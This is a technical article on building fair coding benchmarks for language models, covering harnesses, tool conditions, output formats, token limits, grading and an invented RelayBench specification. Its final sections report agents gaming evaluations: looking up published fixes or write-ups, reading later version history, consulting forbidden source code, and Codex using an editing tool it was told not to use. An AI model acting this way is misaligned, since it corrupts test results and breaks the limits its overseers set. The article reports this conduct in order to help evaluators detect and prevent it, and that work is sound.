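| GPT-4 Turbo, Lite (2024) | 11.0% | 18.0% in SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Verified (2026) | 88.6% | 85.8% in Claude Code |
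| GPT-5.5, Verified (2026) | 82.6% | 76.4% in Codex |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 Verified problems (2026) | 93.1% | 95.1% in Claude Code |

In 2024, specialised commands gave GPT-4 Turbo a clear advantage. Two years later, the plain shell did better in Vals AI's tests. But Claude Code and Codex finished about four times as fast as mini-SWE-agent, the plain-shell agent, and cost less than half as much, so they may have done less work on each problem.

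Chance could also explain some of the gaps. In a study that Liu and Han cite, ten runs of one unchanged set-up on Verified differed by up to six points. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same one, testing seven models offline in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the problems, the same share as rerunning it. On a larger set, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The differences were large for some models, which matters when choosing between a common harness and each developer's own.

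### Why a track needs a written specification

Every model in Bash Only has a bash shell, in which it can run Python, write scripts and test its changes. The SWE-bench team nevertheless describes Bash Only as "No tools, no special scaffold structure", presumably meaning that there are no special tools for searching or editing. According to the more exact package description on PyPI, the main index of Python software, the agent has no tools other than bash. A reader who took "No tools" literally could compare a Bash Only score with a single-pass score from EsoLang-Bench as if both came from the same kind of test.

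A full specification of the tool condition is much better than a label. The SWE-bench blog post from August 2025 prints the whole prompt and configuration. An agent gets up to 250 steps and $3 per problem, each command can run for 60 seconds, and the agent can't continue after it submits. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model receives only the first 5,000 and the last 5,000. These details can decide whether a model succeeds. For instance, the harness will stop a 90-second test suite before it finishes.

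Two parts of this specification are weaker. A dollar limit lets a cheap model do far more work than an expensive one, and a price cut changes the test even if the software stays the same. In Vals AI's runs, Claude Opus 4.8 cost an average of $1.92 per problem and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.01, so a $3 limit could affect Opus but would rarely affect DeepSeek. The configuration also has no setting for internet access, although the prompt allows the model to install missing commands, which usually requires a connection.

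Naming the harness isn't enough to define a tool condition. Vals AI and the SWE-bench team both ran GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI got 75.8% while the SWE-bench team got 72.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Vals AI got 66.6% and the SWE-bench team got 70%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the SWE-bench team's results but lower in Vals AI's. These gaps could come from chance, the harness version or the reasoning settings, and a reader who sees only "mini-SWE-agent" can't tell which.

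*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require each entry to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and an environment hash, a short code that changes if anything in the sandbox's software changes. Leaderboards should also require the reasoning setting. The research group Epoch AI describes a leaderboard, DeepSWE, that does this well. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent without internet access, each reasoning setting has its own entry, and each entry attempts the full set four times.

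### When the harness changes

The SWE-bench team warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable. The older releases searched the model's reply for a command, while the newer ones use the tool-calling interface that providers build into their models. The older releases also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero where possible, but the newer ones don't set it.

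Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a larger break on February 12, 2026, when the group upgraded its harness, sandbox and token limits and the same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI called the new set-up version 2.0.0, reran key models, and left older results out of its default chart.

Suppose model A scored 70% in version 1 of a harness last year, and model B scores 75% in version 2 today. The five-point gap could come from the model or the harness. If A scores 74% when the designer reruns it in version 2, B's lead is only one point. The designer should rerun several old models, because a new version can help one and hurt another. If providers have withdrawn the old models, starting a new track is safer.

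Developers' own agents are harder to keep at one version. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, and Liu and Han's own runs of Claude Code used releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Many releases may make little difference to scores. In the study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain but nearly doubled the number of tokens used.

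### A common harness or each model's best one

Evaluators disagree about whether every model should run in the same harness. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for most models so that scores depend on the model and not on specialised software, though it accepts that a better harness may exist for a given model. Willison agrees that giving every model the same prompt is important for a fair comparison, but points out that Bash Only therefore doesn't measure harness quality.

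That omission matters to people who have to choose a harness. *Harness or Model?* (2026) considers a team that already has a model and needs software to run it. Neither a ranking of models in one harness nor a single score for a developer's model and agent together helps this team. The study therefore runs Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each in its developer's harness and in deepagents, which works with models from any provider.

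The choice of harness also affects cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

Testing every model in the same harness may favor some of them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models with extra training on recordings from one harness lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Models without this training varied far less. The training had probably taught the models habits that worked only with the original commands and message formats. A developer that trains its model mainly in its own agent could reasonably object to a test in someone else's.

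Liu and Han found smaller but substantial effects in models they had not retrained. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Many of its replies hit the output limit, and OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue a reply that was cut off. A ranking from OpenCode alone would therefore underrate this model.

The choice of harness can reverse the ranking of two models. On the 45 hardest problems, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 in two runs with mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. With OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 27 both times and HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. Some of the reversal could be due to chance, since Liu and Han estimate that a set of 45 problems reveals a 12-point difference between harnesses only about half the time. Even so, results from just one of these harnesses are weak evidence that either model is the better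 programmer.

As a compromise, Epoch AI's harness gives all models the same shell, Anthropic-style text editor, and OpenAI-style patching tool. Models from both companies therefore have a familiar way to edit files, but models from other companies may not.

Rankings are harder to interpret when models use different harnesses. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. The researchers name the harness beside each score, so readers can see that they are comparing two systems. The scores don't show which model would do better in the same harness, and the difference is too small to rank even the systems with confidence. Dan and colleagues also found that changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy, but they tested this only with open-weight models.

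A common harness suits a benchmark that ranks models. If the benchmark is meant to help people choose a product, it should test developers' own agents and report their cost as well. Where the budget allows, running a few models in both tracks will show how much their ranking depends on the software. The designer should also repeat each of these models' runs in the same harness, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs could look like an effect of the harness.

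### Two tracks of an invented benchmark

RelayBench is an invented benchmark with 300 problems that require a model to write programs in Relay, an invented language for controlling factory machines. One track tests what a model can write in a single answer, and the other gives every model the same shell.

| Item | Single-answer track | Shared-shell track |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model writes a correct Relay program in one answer | How often the model delivers a correct Relay program when it can test and revise drafts in this harness |
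| Problems | All 300, dataset version 1.0 | The same |
| Prompt | Task and complete language guide | The same, plus instructions for the shell |
| Harness | relay-once 1.0 | relay-shell 1.0 |
| Tools | None; the provider's code execution and search are off | Linux shell, Python and the Relay interpreter, with a published environment hash; the provider's own tools are off |
| Feedback | None | The output of the model's own commands, but no results from the hidden tests |
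| Internet access | None | None; the sandbox can reach only the model's address |
| Graded submissions | One | One |
| Limits per attempt | 64,000 output tokens, including reasoning | 2 million tokens, not counting input the provider has cached; 200 commands; 60 seconds per command |
| Reasoning setting | The provider's highest; any other setting is a separate entry | The same |
| Form of answer | A Relay program of up to 20,000 characters, in the reply | A Relay program of up to 20,000 characters, in a named file; the model may write it with a script |
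| Saved files | None | The harness empties the folder after every attempt |
| Attempts and score | Four per problem; average pass@1 | Four per problem; average pass@1, with pass^4 beside it |
| Failed runs | Repeat an attempt after a service fault; count an attempt that reaches a limit as a failure | The same |
| Changes | A new prompt, limit or harness version starts a new track | The same, after rerunning three earlier models in both versions |

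The two tracks use the same guide and allow the same number of submissions, so neither the guide nor the submission limit can explain a difference in scores. The shell track still has a larger token budget and lets the model use a generator, and either could raise its score even if the model never ran a draft. A track for developers' own agents could keep most of the entries in the right-hand column, but those for the prompt, harness and tools would instead give each agent's exact version and settings, with the date of the run.

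## Setting up the test without tools

In RelayBench's single-answer track, the model gets no clarification of unclear sentences and no feedback if its answer is in the wrong format. Any mistake in the set-up therefore counts against the model, so the designer has to do most of the checking before the first run.

### The prompt and the reference answers

The prompt for a Relay problem should give the version of the language, the available libraries, the range of the inputs, the exact form of the output (down to the final line break), the time limit and the limit on the reply. It should also tell the model that it has one attempt and no tools, because a model trained as an agent may otherwise ask to run a command and stop there. A good way to check the prompt is to give it to a programmer who had no part in writing the benchmark. Every question that person asks, such as whether the numbers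 in an addition problem can be negative, shows that the prompt is missing a fact.

Each problem also needs proof that it can be solved under the conditions of the test. This requirement would have kept the impossible River Crossing puzzles out of the Apple team's test. Sharma and Chopra argue that their problems are solvable because all five languages are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any algorithm. This shows that a correct program exists, but not that it fits in one reply or finishes in time.

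A reference answer is much better proof if it goes through the same extraction, sandbox and grader as the models' answers. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for 56 tasks that each require a single shell command. Its machine-built reference solved every task, and its grader rejected all 197 deliberately damaged results used to test it.

### The output limit

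Evaluators can estimate how many tokens a model needs from the length of the reference answer. Suppose the longest one for RelayBench has 18,000 characters, which one model's tokeniser splits into 6,000 tokens and another's into 9,000. The second model has 55,000 of its 64,000 tokens left for reasoning after allowing for the answer. If it drafts the whole program three times before answering, the drafts use 27,000 of those.

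A low output limit can greatly reduce a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing only the output limit. The model solved 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59.2% of its answers, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off 0.2%. With reasoning switched on, it used all 256 tokens on reasoning, never reached its answer and scored 8.4%. Asking for shorter reasoning does not remove the need for a higher limit, since the model used 433 tokens on average when Verma asked for 256 tokens of reasoning.

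Verma recommends raising the token limit on a separate set of problems until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops rising. This often adds little computation, because a model that has finished its answer doesn't use the remaining tokens. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average answer length from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

Some models will reach any token limit in some attempts. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B 100 hard programming-contest problems five times each. The model reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of the 500 attempts and scored 66.8%. Raising the limit to 250,000 increased the score only to 70.0%. In eight attempts the model became unstable and used all the tokens without writing any code, once repeating one phrase 7,743 times. A designer can reasonably count such an answer as the model's failure, but should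 read a few of the cut-off answers first.

### Samples and the provider's service

The designer should fix the number of attempts before seeing any scores, since adding attempts until the result looks good would bias it. RelayBench's four attempts at each of 300 problems give 1,200 answers per model. Repeated attempts are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Verma found that changing only the software routine that computes attention altered the text of 39–55% of answers.

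The provider can also affect results. Gao and colleagues traced most of the variation between their runs to a gateway, a service that passes each request to one of several providers, and used a fixed provider for their main results. Fan (2026) reports in *Capacity, Not Format* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% in one condition and then 60% and 63% in later repeats, probably because the provider had changed something. It is therefore best to run the models being compared within the same few days and to keep every raw reply.

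The designer also has to confirm that the provider isn't running code or searches behind the interface. Sharma and Chopra switched web access off, but the designer should test whether such a setting works. Each test should tell the model to use any tools it has. To test for code execution, the designer can ask for the SHA-256 hash of a long random string, which a model without a code interpreter will almost certainly get wrong. To test for search, the designer can publish a random word on a new web page and ask the model for it. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the tools are off, because the model may not have used them, so the designer should also check the provider's usage records for tool calls.

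### Code inside JSON

Many harnesses ask for the program inside a JSON object because software can read it easily. Take this Python program:

```python
name = input()
print("Hello,\n" + name)
```

To put it in a JSON field, the model has to write:

```json
{"code": "name = input()\nprint(\"Hello,\\n\" + name)"}
```

The line break between the two statements becomes `\n`, each quotation mark gets a backslash, and the backslash already in the program becomes two. If the model forgets the backslash before a quotation mark, the field ends early and the parser rejects the reply. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that lost a C program this way. *TraceCoder* (2026) reports that Gemini often left real line breaks and tabs inside the field, and that a better parser cut failed repairs from about 50% of rounds to 15%.

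The model can also escape too much. If it writes `\\n` between the statements, the JSON is valid but the decoded program is one long line that Python rejects. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, warn that this mistake brings pass rates close to zero unless the harness corrects it. But a harness that turns every `\n` into a line break would also split the text inside `print`, breaking a correct program.

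### What experiments on format have found

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) showed that strict formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks, although they sometimes helped with classification. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports that in tests run the same month by the coding assistant Aider, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5% with code in Markdown and 54.1% with code in JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6% to 51.1%, while one version of GPT-4o hardly changed. Aider's earlier *GPT code editing benchmarks* had suggested that a complicated format takes some of the model's attention away from the code.

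The effect of output format varies among newer models. Jadhav and colleagues repaired escaping errors before grading HumanEval+ answers. GPT-4o averaged 83.6% with no required format, 81.0% with JSON and 86.0% with XML, while GPT-4.1 scored within about a point of 89% in all three. The reasoning model o3-mini scored only 59.8% with a plain prompt but 88.6% with JSON. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the template complements the model's hidden reasoning. A fault in extracting unwrapped code could produce the same pattern, so anyone who gets a result like this should read the failed answers before attributing the gain to JSON.

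Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic. Just asking for a format lowered the scores of the six open-weight models by an average of 3.9 points. Three of the four commercial models lost almost nothing or improved. Most of the loss disappeared when a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second reply. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to code, where an answer must follow a grammar to be correct.

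A low output limit can make a format look worse than it is. Fan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 hard mathematics problems and asked for a long JSON object with many fields. The model scored 52.5%, compared with 88.7% for free text, but 49% of the JSON answers had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini also did much worse with JSON, but a higher limit didn't help it, so the limit can't explain every loss.

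### Patches and answers without comment

A patch saves tokens when a file is long, but the model has more chances to make a mistake. The usual format, a unified diff, includes the line number where each change begins and the number of lines it covers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models did far worse with such formats than when they wrote out the full code, even if the prompt numbered every line. *SWE-Tester* (2026) therefore uses search-and-replace, where the model quotes the old text and writes the new. This avoids line numbers but doesn't suit every model. One model in *Diff-XYZ* (2025) scored zero with it on every task. For programs as short as RelayBench's, asking for the whole file is simpler.

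Sharma and Chopra told models to output only valid code, with no explanation or Markdown. Extra text can interfere with the program. If a model begins a Brainfuck answer with "Here is the program, as requested.", the comma reads the first character of the input and the full stop prints it.

But forbidding commentary can stop a model from reasoning if it cannot reason privately before answering. When Fan allowed GPT-4o only a JSON object containing the answer, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding a field for reasoning raised it to 58.7%. Forcing a model to answer through a tool call can have the same effect. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% this way, compared with 60% in free text, because it filled in the answer without working anything out.

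Markdown is easier to write than JSON, but its code blocks can break. A model usually puts code between two lines of three backticks, called fences, and a program that prints such a line can close the block early. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that 38.0% of complete answers had the right content but broken or unsafe fences. They asked for whole Markdown documents, many with one block inside another, so a reply containing a single program should break less often.

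The best format for most single-pass tests is plain text between two marker lines that can't occur in the language. The model can reason before the first marker, and the harness should copy the text between the markers unchanged and save it directly to a file. When Li and colleagues pasted stored shell commands unescaped into another command, success fell by 55.4–73.2 points, although the models' answers were the same. Correct escaping restored the original results.

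### Grammar-restricted decoding

Grammar-restricted decoding prevents syntax errors by setting the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero and scaling up the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over every allowed token u)

Suppose a model gives a backtick a probability of 0.6, a plus sign 0.3 and a left bracket 0.1. If the grammar forbids backticks, the plus sign's probability rises to 0.75 and the bracket's to 0.25. A finished program always follows the grammar, but an answer that hits the output limit may be incomplete.

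A syntactically valid program can still be wrong. Python's grammar allows both `return a + b` and `return a - b`, as well as references to variables that don't exist. Lee and colleagues found that restricting the open-weight models' output raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics under an XML grammar because it filled the answer field with phrases about solving the problem instead of an answer.

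Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format hurts performance more than enforcing it, whereas Verma found the opposite in three models. Asking for JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 3.4 points and enforcing it lowered the score by another 25.3, but enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2. The two studies used different problems and mostly different models, and neither tested code, so a benchmark designer can't assume that enforcing a format with a grammar is harmless or that it will help.

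Other systems enforce more than grammar. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) also tracks which variables exist and their types, and for one video game it extends the guarantee to runtime errors. A score obtained this way is even weaker evidence of whether the model knows the language. Results with any such restriction need their own label, such as "unaided, Relay grammar enforced", and a separate track. The specification should include the grammar and the version of the software that enforces it.

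### Sorting the failures

A score of zero could come from a bad program or a bad test. Sorting failures by where they occurred shows where to look for the cause. EsoLang-Bench, for example, separates compile, runtime and logic errors.

| Failure | How to recognise it | What to check in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | The provider reports that the reply reached the output limit | Whether the limit is too low |
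| Unparseable | The reply is complete, but the harness finds no program or the interpreter rejects it | The wrapper, the extraction rule and the language guide |
| Crashing | The program starts, then stops with an error or runs out of time | Missing libraries, the interpreter's version and the time limit |
| Wrong | The program finishes but gives the wrong output | Unclear wording, wrong expected outputs and harmless differences in spacing |

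The order matters because a program that was cut off may also fail to parse, or crash when it calls a function the model hadn't written yet. The harness should also compare the output even when the program reports no error, since 23.4–47.0% of failed commands in *QuoteBench* reported success.

If most models fail in the same way, the test is a likely cause, but if only one does, the answer format may not suit that model. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a test of recruitment decisions, the parser could read only 34% of MiniMax-M3's 872 answers, compared with at least 97.8% for every other model. A simple text search found a clear verdict in all 872, and 70% of those verdicts were right.

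A benchmark should count refusals and service faults separately. In tests by Gao and colleagues, nine of Claude Fable 5's 500 answers contained no code. Six of those nine were safety refusals, which a higher output limit would not have changed.

### Partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring suits most programs, because a customer can't use an addition program that fails on negative numbers. But it discards information about how close a failing program came to being correct, which matters when nearly every score is zero.

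Giving partial credit for the share of tests passed makes the score depend heavily on which tests the designer chose. One of EsoLang-Bench's six tests for addition is `0 0`, so a program that always prints 0 would earn a sixth of the marks without adding anything. If the designer added six more tests with small positive numbers, a program that can't handle negative numbers would score higher without getting better.

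Partial credit makes more sense when the parts are useful separately, such as ten independent settings in a configuration file. For a list of moves, the position of the first illegal move is more informative than the share of legal moves. For programs, the main score should normally be all-or-nothing, with the number of tests passed published beside it to help explain failures.

### One hundred answers before and after a repair

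Suppose an early version of RelayBench asks for programs in a JSON field, and a model gives one answer to each of 100 problems. It passes 46. Another 14 answers can't be parsed, ten because of double-escaped line breaks and four because of real syntax errors. The designer corrects the line breaks outside quoted text and grades the same stored answers again. Of the ten repaired programs, seven pass, one crashes and two print the wrong output.

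| Result | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 46 | 53 |
| Truncated | 12 | 12 |
| Unparseable | 14 | 4 |
| Crashing | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | 22 | 24 |

If a second model scored 50 with no format errors, fixing the extraction would reverse the ranking. With 100 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the two sets of results are independent, so neither lead would be strong evidence that one model is better. But the seven-point gain is certain for these answers, because only the extraction changed.

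The repair must follow one fixed rule for every model. It may undo the wrapping, but it must not add a bracket that the model left out. The harness also must not try several ways of extracting the code and keep whichever passes the hidden tests, because that would use the tests to choose the answer. The choice of extraction rule can change the score substantially. Verma scored the same stored set of mathematics answers with three plausible rules and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

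The main score should be 46 if the claim is about a product that needs valid JSON and has no repair step, and 53 if the claim is about writing Relay. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a test of finding evidence, reports format and content separately, which would suit RelayBench too.

The repair does not fix the 12 truncated answers. Leaving them out would give 53 of 88, or 60%, but this probably overstates the model's ability, since harder problems tend to need longer answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) counts such answers as failures. To find out whether the limit was too low, the designer should raise it and run all 100 problems again. Rerunning only the 12 could raise the score but never lower it, because the model would retry problems it had failed and none of the 53 it had passed.

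## Setting up the test with tools

A test can be unfair even if every model has the same tools. In RelayBench's shell track, a model can run and repair its program before submitting, but trouble with the harness can make it fail a problem it could have solved in a single answer.

### When a compiler lowers the score

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested models on CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), a benchmark of hardware-design tasks. CVDP has a non-agentic subset, which a model should be able to solve from the prompt alone, and an agentic subset for models that can use a shell.

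The researchers ran the agentic subset with and without tools. Without tools, the model received all the relevant files in its prompt and answered in one pass. With tools, it received only the task statement and had to find the files itself using Linux commands. It could compile its design and simulate the circuit. To submit its work, it had to edit the design file rather than type an answer, and then signal that it had finished.

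The team then rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. The new version told the model to read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, check the result and finish. A final condition added two more programs for checking designs.

| Model | No tools | Basic harness | Better system prompt | More checking programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
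| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 22.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 42.0% | 45.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the basic harness, Kimi lost 12 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost five, while Opus gained seven and GPT Codex-5.3 gained four. The percentages fit a set of 92 problems, which makes each problem worth about 1.1 points, so GLM's four scores differ by a single problem. The paper elsewhere gives GLM's score in the basic harness as 43.5%, which is another reason to treat small differences with caution.

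Crashes probably explain much of the drop in Kimi's score with tools. In the basic harness, 39.1% of its runs crashed, compared with 9.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If no crashed run passed, Kimi solved about 36% of the problems where its run finished, slightly more than it solved without tools. The same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro about 47%, almost exactly its score without tools. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, since harder problems may cause more crashes.

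The better prompt reduced Kimi's crash rate to 25.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 1.7%. It also reduced GLM's from 27.2% to 12.0%, but GLM solved one fewer problem. A run that doesn't crash can still produce a wrong design. Across the models and set-ups that Yubeaton and colleagues examined, 50–96% of failures were runs that finished with a wrong design.

A run can also crash when the model's work is sensible. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a circuit that generates pseudorandom numbers, fixed a compiler error and started a simulation. The simulation printed so much text that the next request exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens, and the provider rejected the request. A harness that shortens long outputs, as mini-SWE-agent does, would probably have prevented the crash.

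The rule about files is realistic, because an engineer has to deliver a file. But the team's basic system prompt, adapted from CVDP's, told the model to finish by writing a patch, while the harness graded the edited files. A model could therefore have failed because it wrote a correct patch without applying it. The new prompt told models to edit the files directly.

Models also differed in how they used the tools. In the basic harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated its design in 18.0% of runs. GLM did so in 96.7% and compiled about six times per run, but scored much lower. Gemini's correct runs included a simulation more often than its incorrect ones (27.2% against 7.8%). This doesn't prove that simulating caused the success, because the model may have simulated more often on problems that were easier to test. Agents can also write faulty tests for their own work.

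### Why CVDP's two subsets can't be subtracted

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.6% on CVDP's non-agentic subset and 42.4% with tools on the agentic one. This 16-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the subsets contain different problems, and those in the agentic subset were chosen because they were expected to need tools and several rounds of work. When Gemini attempted the same agentic problems with and without tools, it scored five points lower with them.

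For some models, subtracting across the subsets even gives the wrong direction of change. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to lose 7.2 points, from 50.7% to 43.5%, although tools raised its score on the agentic subset by 6.7 points. GPT Codex-5.3 appears to lose 4.0 points but actually gained 3.7. Yubeaton and colleagues sometimes make this comparison across subsets, for example in describing most models' scores with tools as lower than the non-agentic baseline. RelayBench avoids this error by using the same 300 problems in both tracks.

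### The same abilities through different interfaces

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tried to keep what agents could do the same while changing how they did it. In July, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with three sets of tools:

- its usual tools
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, but no special tools for editing files
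- a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands and remembers variables from one call to the next.

The agents attempted 93 computing tasks and 100 SWE-bench bug fixes three times each with every set of tools. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between sets, and none of the main comparisons was statistically significant. The single tool's cost relative to the cheaper of the other two sets varied much more than the pass rates did.

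| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 24.6% lower | 6.7% lower (not significant) |
| Bug fixes | 14.4% higher (not significant) | 19.9% lower |

On the bug fixes, Claude Code wrote 39.9% more output tokens with the single tool, apparently because it had to write every edit as a script. Codex often combined several look-ups in one script and made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9. A limit on dollars or tool calls could therefore stop the same agent at different points depending on its tools.

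Codex has no setting that turns off its own editing tool, so the researchers told it not to use the tool. They then checked the logs from one round of bug fixes and found that Codex had still used it to change files 7 times in one restricted condition and 4 times in the other, compared with 344 times when it was allowed. This is a good check for any benchmark that restricts tools through instructions, although an agent could still have made similar edits through the shell.

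*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, August 2026) compared six tool layouts on 65 bug-fixing problems. The simplest had only a shell. Four others each added one thing to the shell: basic commands for searching, viewing and editing files; a search assistant that takes questions in plain language; a list for tracking hypotheses; or a scratchpad. The sixth replaced the shell with Python. Each of three models attempted every problem ten times with each layout, for 11,700 runs in total.

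Each model solved a similar share of the problems with every layout, but the layout sometimes affected how consistently it solved them. With the basic commands, Qwen3Coder-30B's pass^9 rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Kimi K2.5's rose only from 26.6% to 28.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 25.2% to 28.3%. Qwen gained most, probably because it had been making the most mistakes with the shell. The basic commands reduced its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run.

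The Python layout was the most efficient, taking 28–40% fewer steps than the shell, depending on the model. The basic commands reduced Qwen's input tokens by 32% but increased Kimi's and Sonnet's by 20%. Those two models often combined several operations in one shell command, which the basic commands split into more turns. The hypothesis list and scratchpad made little difference, since the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have done anyway.

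The layout of the tools may matter less to the average score once the harness works reliably. This may explain why these studies seem to contradict the CVDP results, where a new system prompt changed some scores substantially. In CVDP's basic harness, almost four in ten of Kimi's runs crashed. Even in a reliable harness, the layout can affect cost and pass^k, so a designer who reports either should keep it fixed. With 65 problems, the August study is also too small to rule out differences of a few points in the average score.

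### When a tool can reach the answer

NIST warns that an agent that can run code has many unintended ways to solve a task. In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published examples from its own tests. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install missing packages. Programmers have since fixed the bugs that the benchmark uses as tasks, so the latest version of each project usually contains a solution.

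OpenAI's o3 found newer code online and used it to solve 2 of 498 problems. CAISI found no cases of the other four models in this comparison doing this successfully. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 got answers from published write-ups three times and o3 did so once.

An agent can sometimes find an answer without the internet. CAISI found that one Cybench solution was in a configuration file that agents could open. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes stored in a project's version history, though CAISI found no case where it viewed the fix it had been asked to write.

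Two problems out of 498 add only 0.4 percentage points to a score, which is less than many models' scores vary between runs. CAISI cautions that its search may have missed some cases. It also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

The rate can be far higher on other benchmarks. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, and asks it to write new source code that produces the same behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers allowed internet access but told agents not to look up the original source code, which is public. Nine language-model reviewers then examined each run and, by majority vote, flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, but only 1% of GPT-5 mini's.

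These rates depend partly on what counts as cheating. The reviewers disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three models with high rates. In one case, Sonnet read the code of third-party libraries stored on the machine, but not the source of the program it was recreating. Five reviewers considered this a violation and four did not.

Even so, it makes sense that agents looked up answers more often on ProgramBench than on SWE-bench. Recreating a whole program takes much more work than fixing one bug, and a program's help text often reveals which public project it came from.

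### Closing the leaks

Blocking the network is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues now run ProgramBench offline. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the same change to CAISI's coding tests, though agents in CAISI's security tests can still install packages and reach approved sites. CAISI's agents had mostly used the internet to install software, so a designer who blocks access should first put the necessary packages in the sandbox.

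The designer should also remove any version history later than the task's date. Yang, Yu and Desell replace a project's whole history with a single snapshot before each run, and clear the agent's changes between tool conditions. Build files and downloaded packages can reveal answers too. In early versions of ProgramBench, the team compiled each program in the agent's sandbox and then deleted the source code, but some traces remained. The team now compiles each program elsewhere and copies only the finished program into the sandbox, with permissions that prevent the agent from reading its machine code.

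The prompt should state the rules that the evaluators will enforce and no others. One of CAISI's old prompts told agents not to look up additional details about a security flaw, although the evaluators thought it was reasonable to download and inspect the affected software. An agent that followed this rule could have scored lower than one that ignored it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a later study that uses ProgramBench, has a clearer prompt, which tells every system that it has no internet access and can use only the packages already installed. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) keeps ProgramBench's original ban on finding the source code, with a warning that an automated judge will disqualify offenders.

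Evaluators also need to read the transcripts, which record everything an agent did in a run. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre used language models to search its transcripts because there were too many to read by hand. These model reviewers worked better when they had the intended solution and examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and then refined the instructions. It also combined the judgements of several reviewers, because any one of them could occasionally be wrong.

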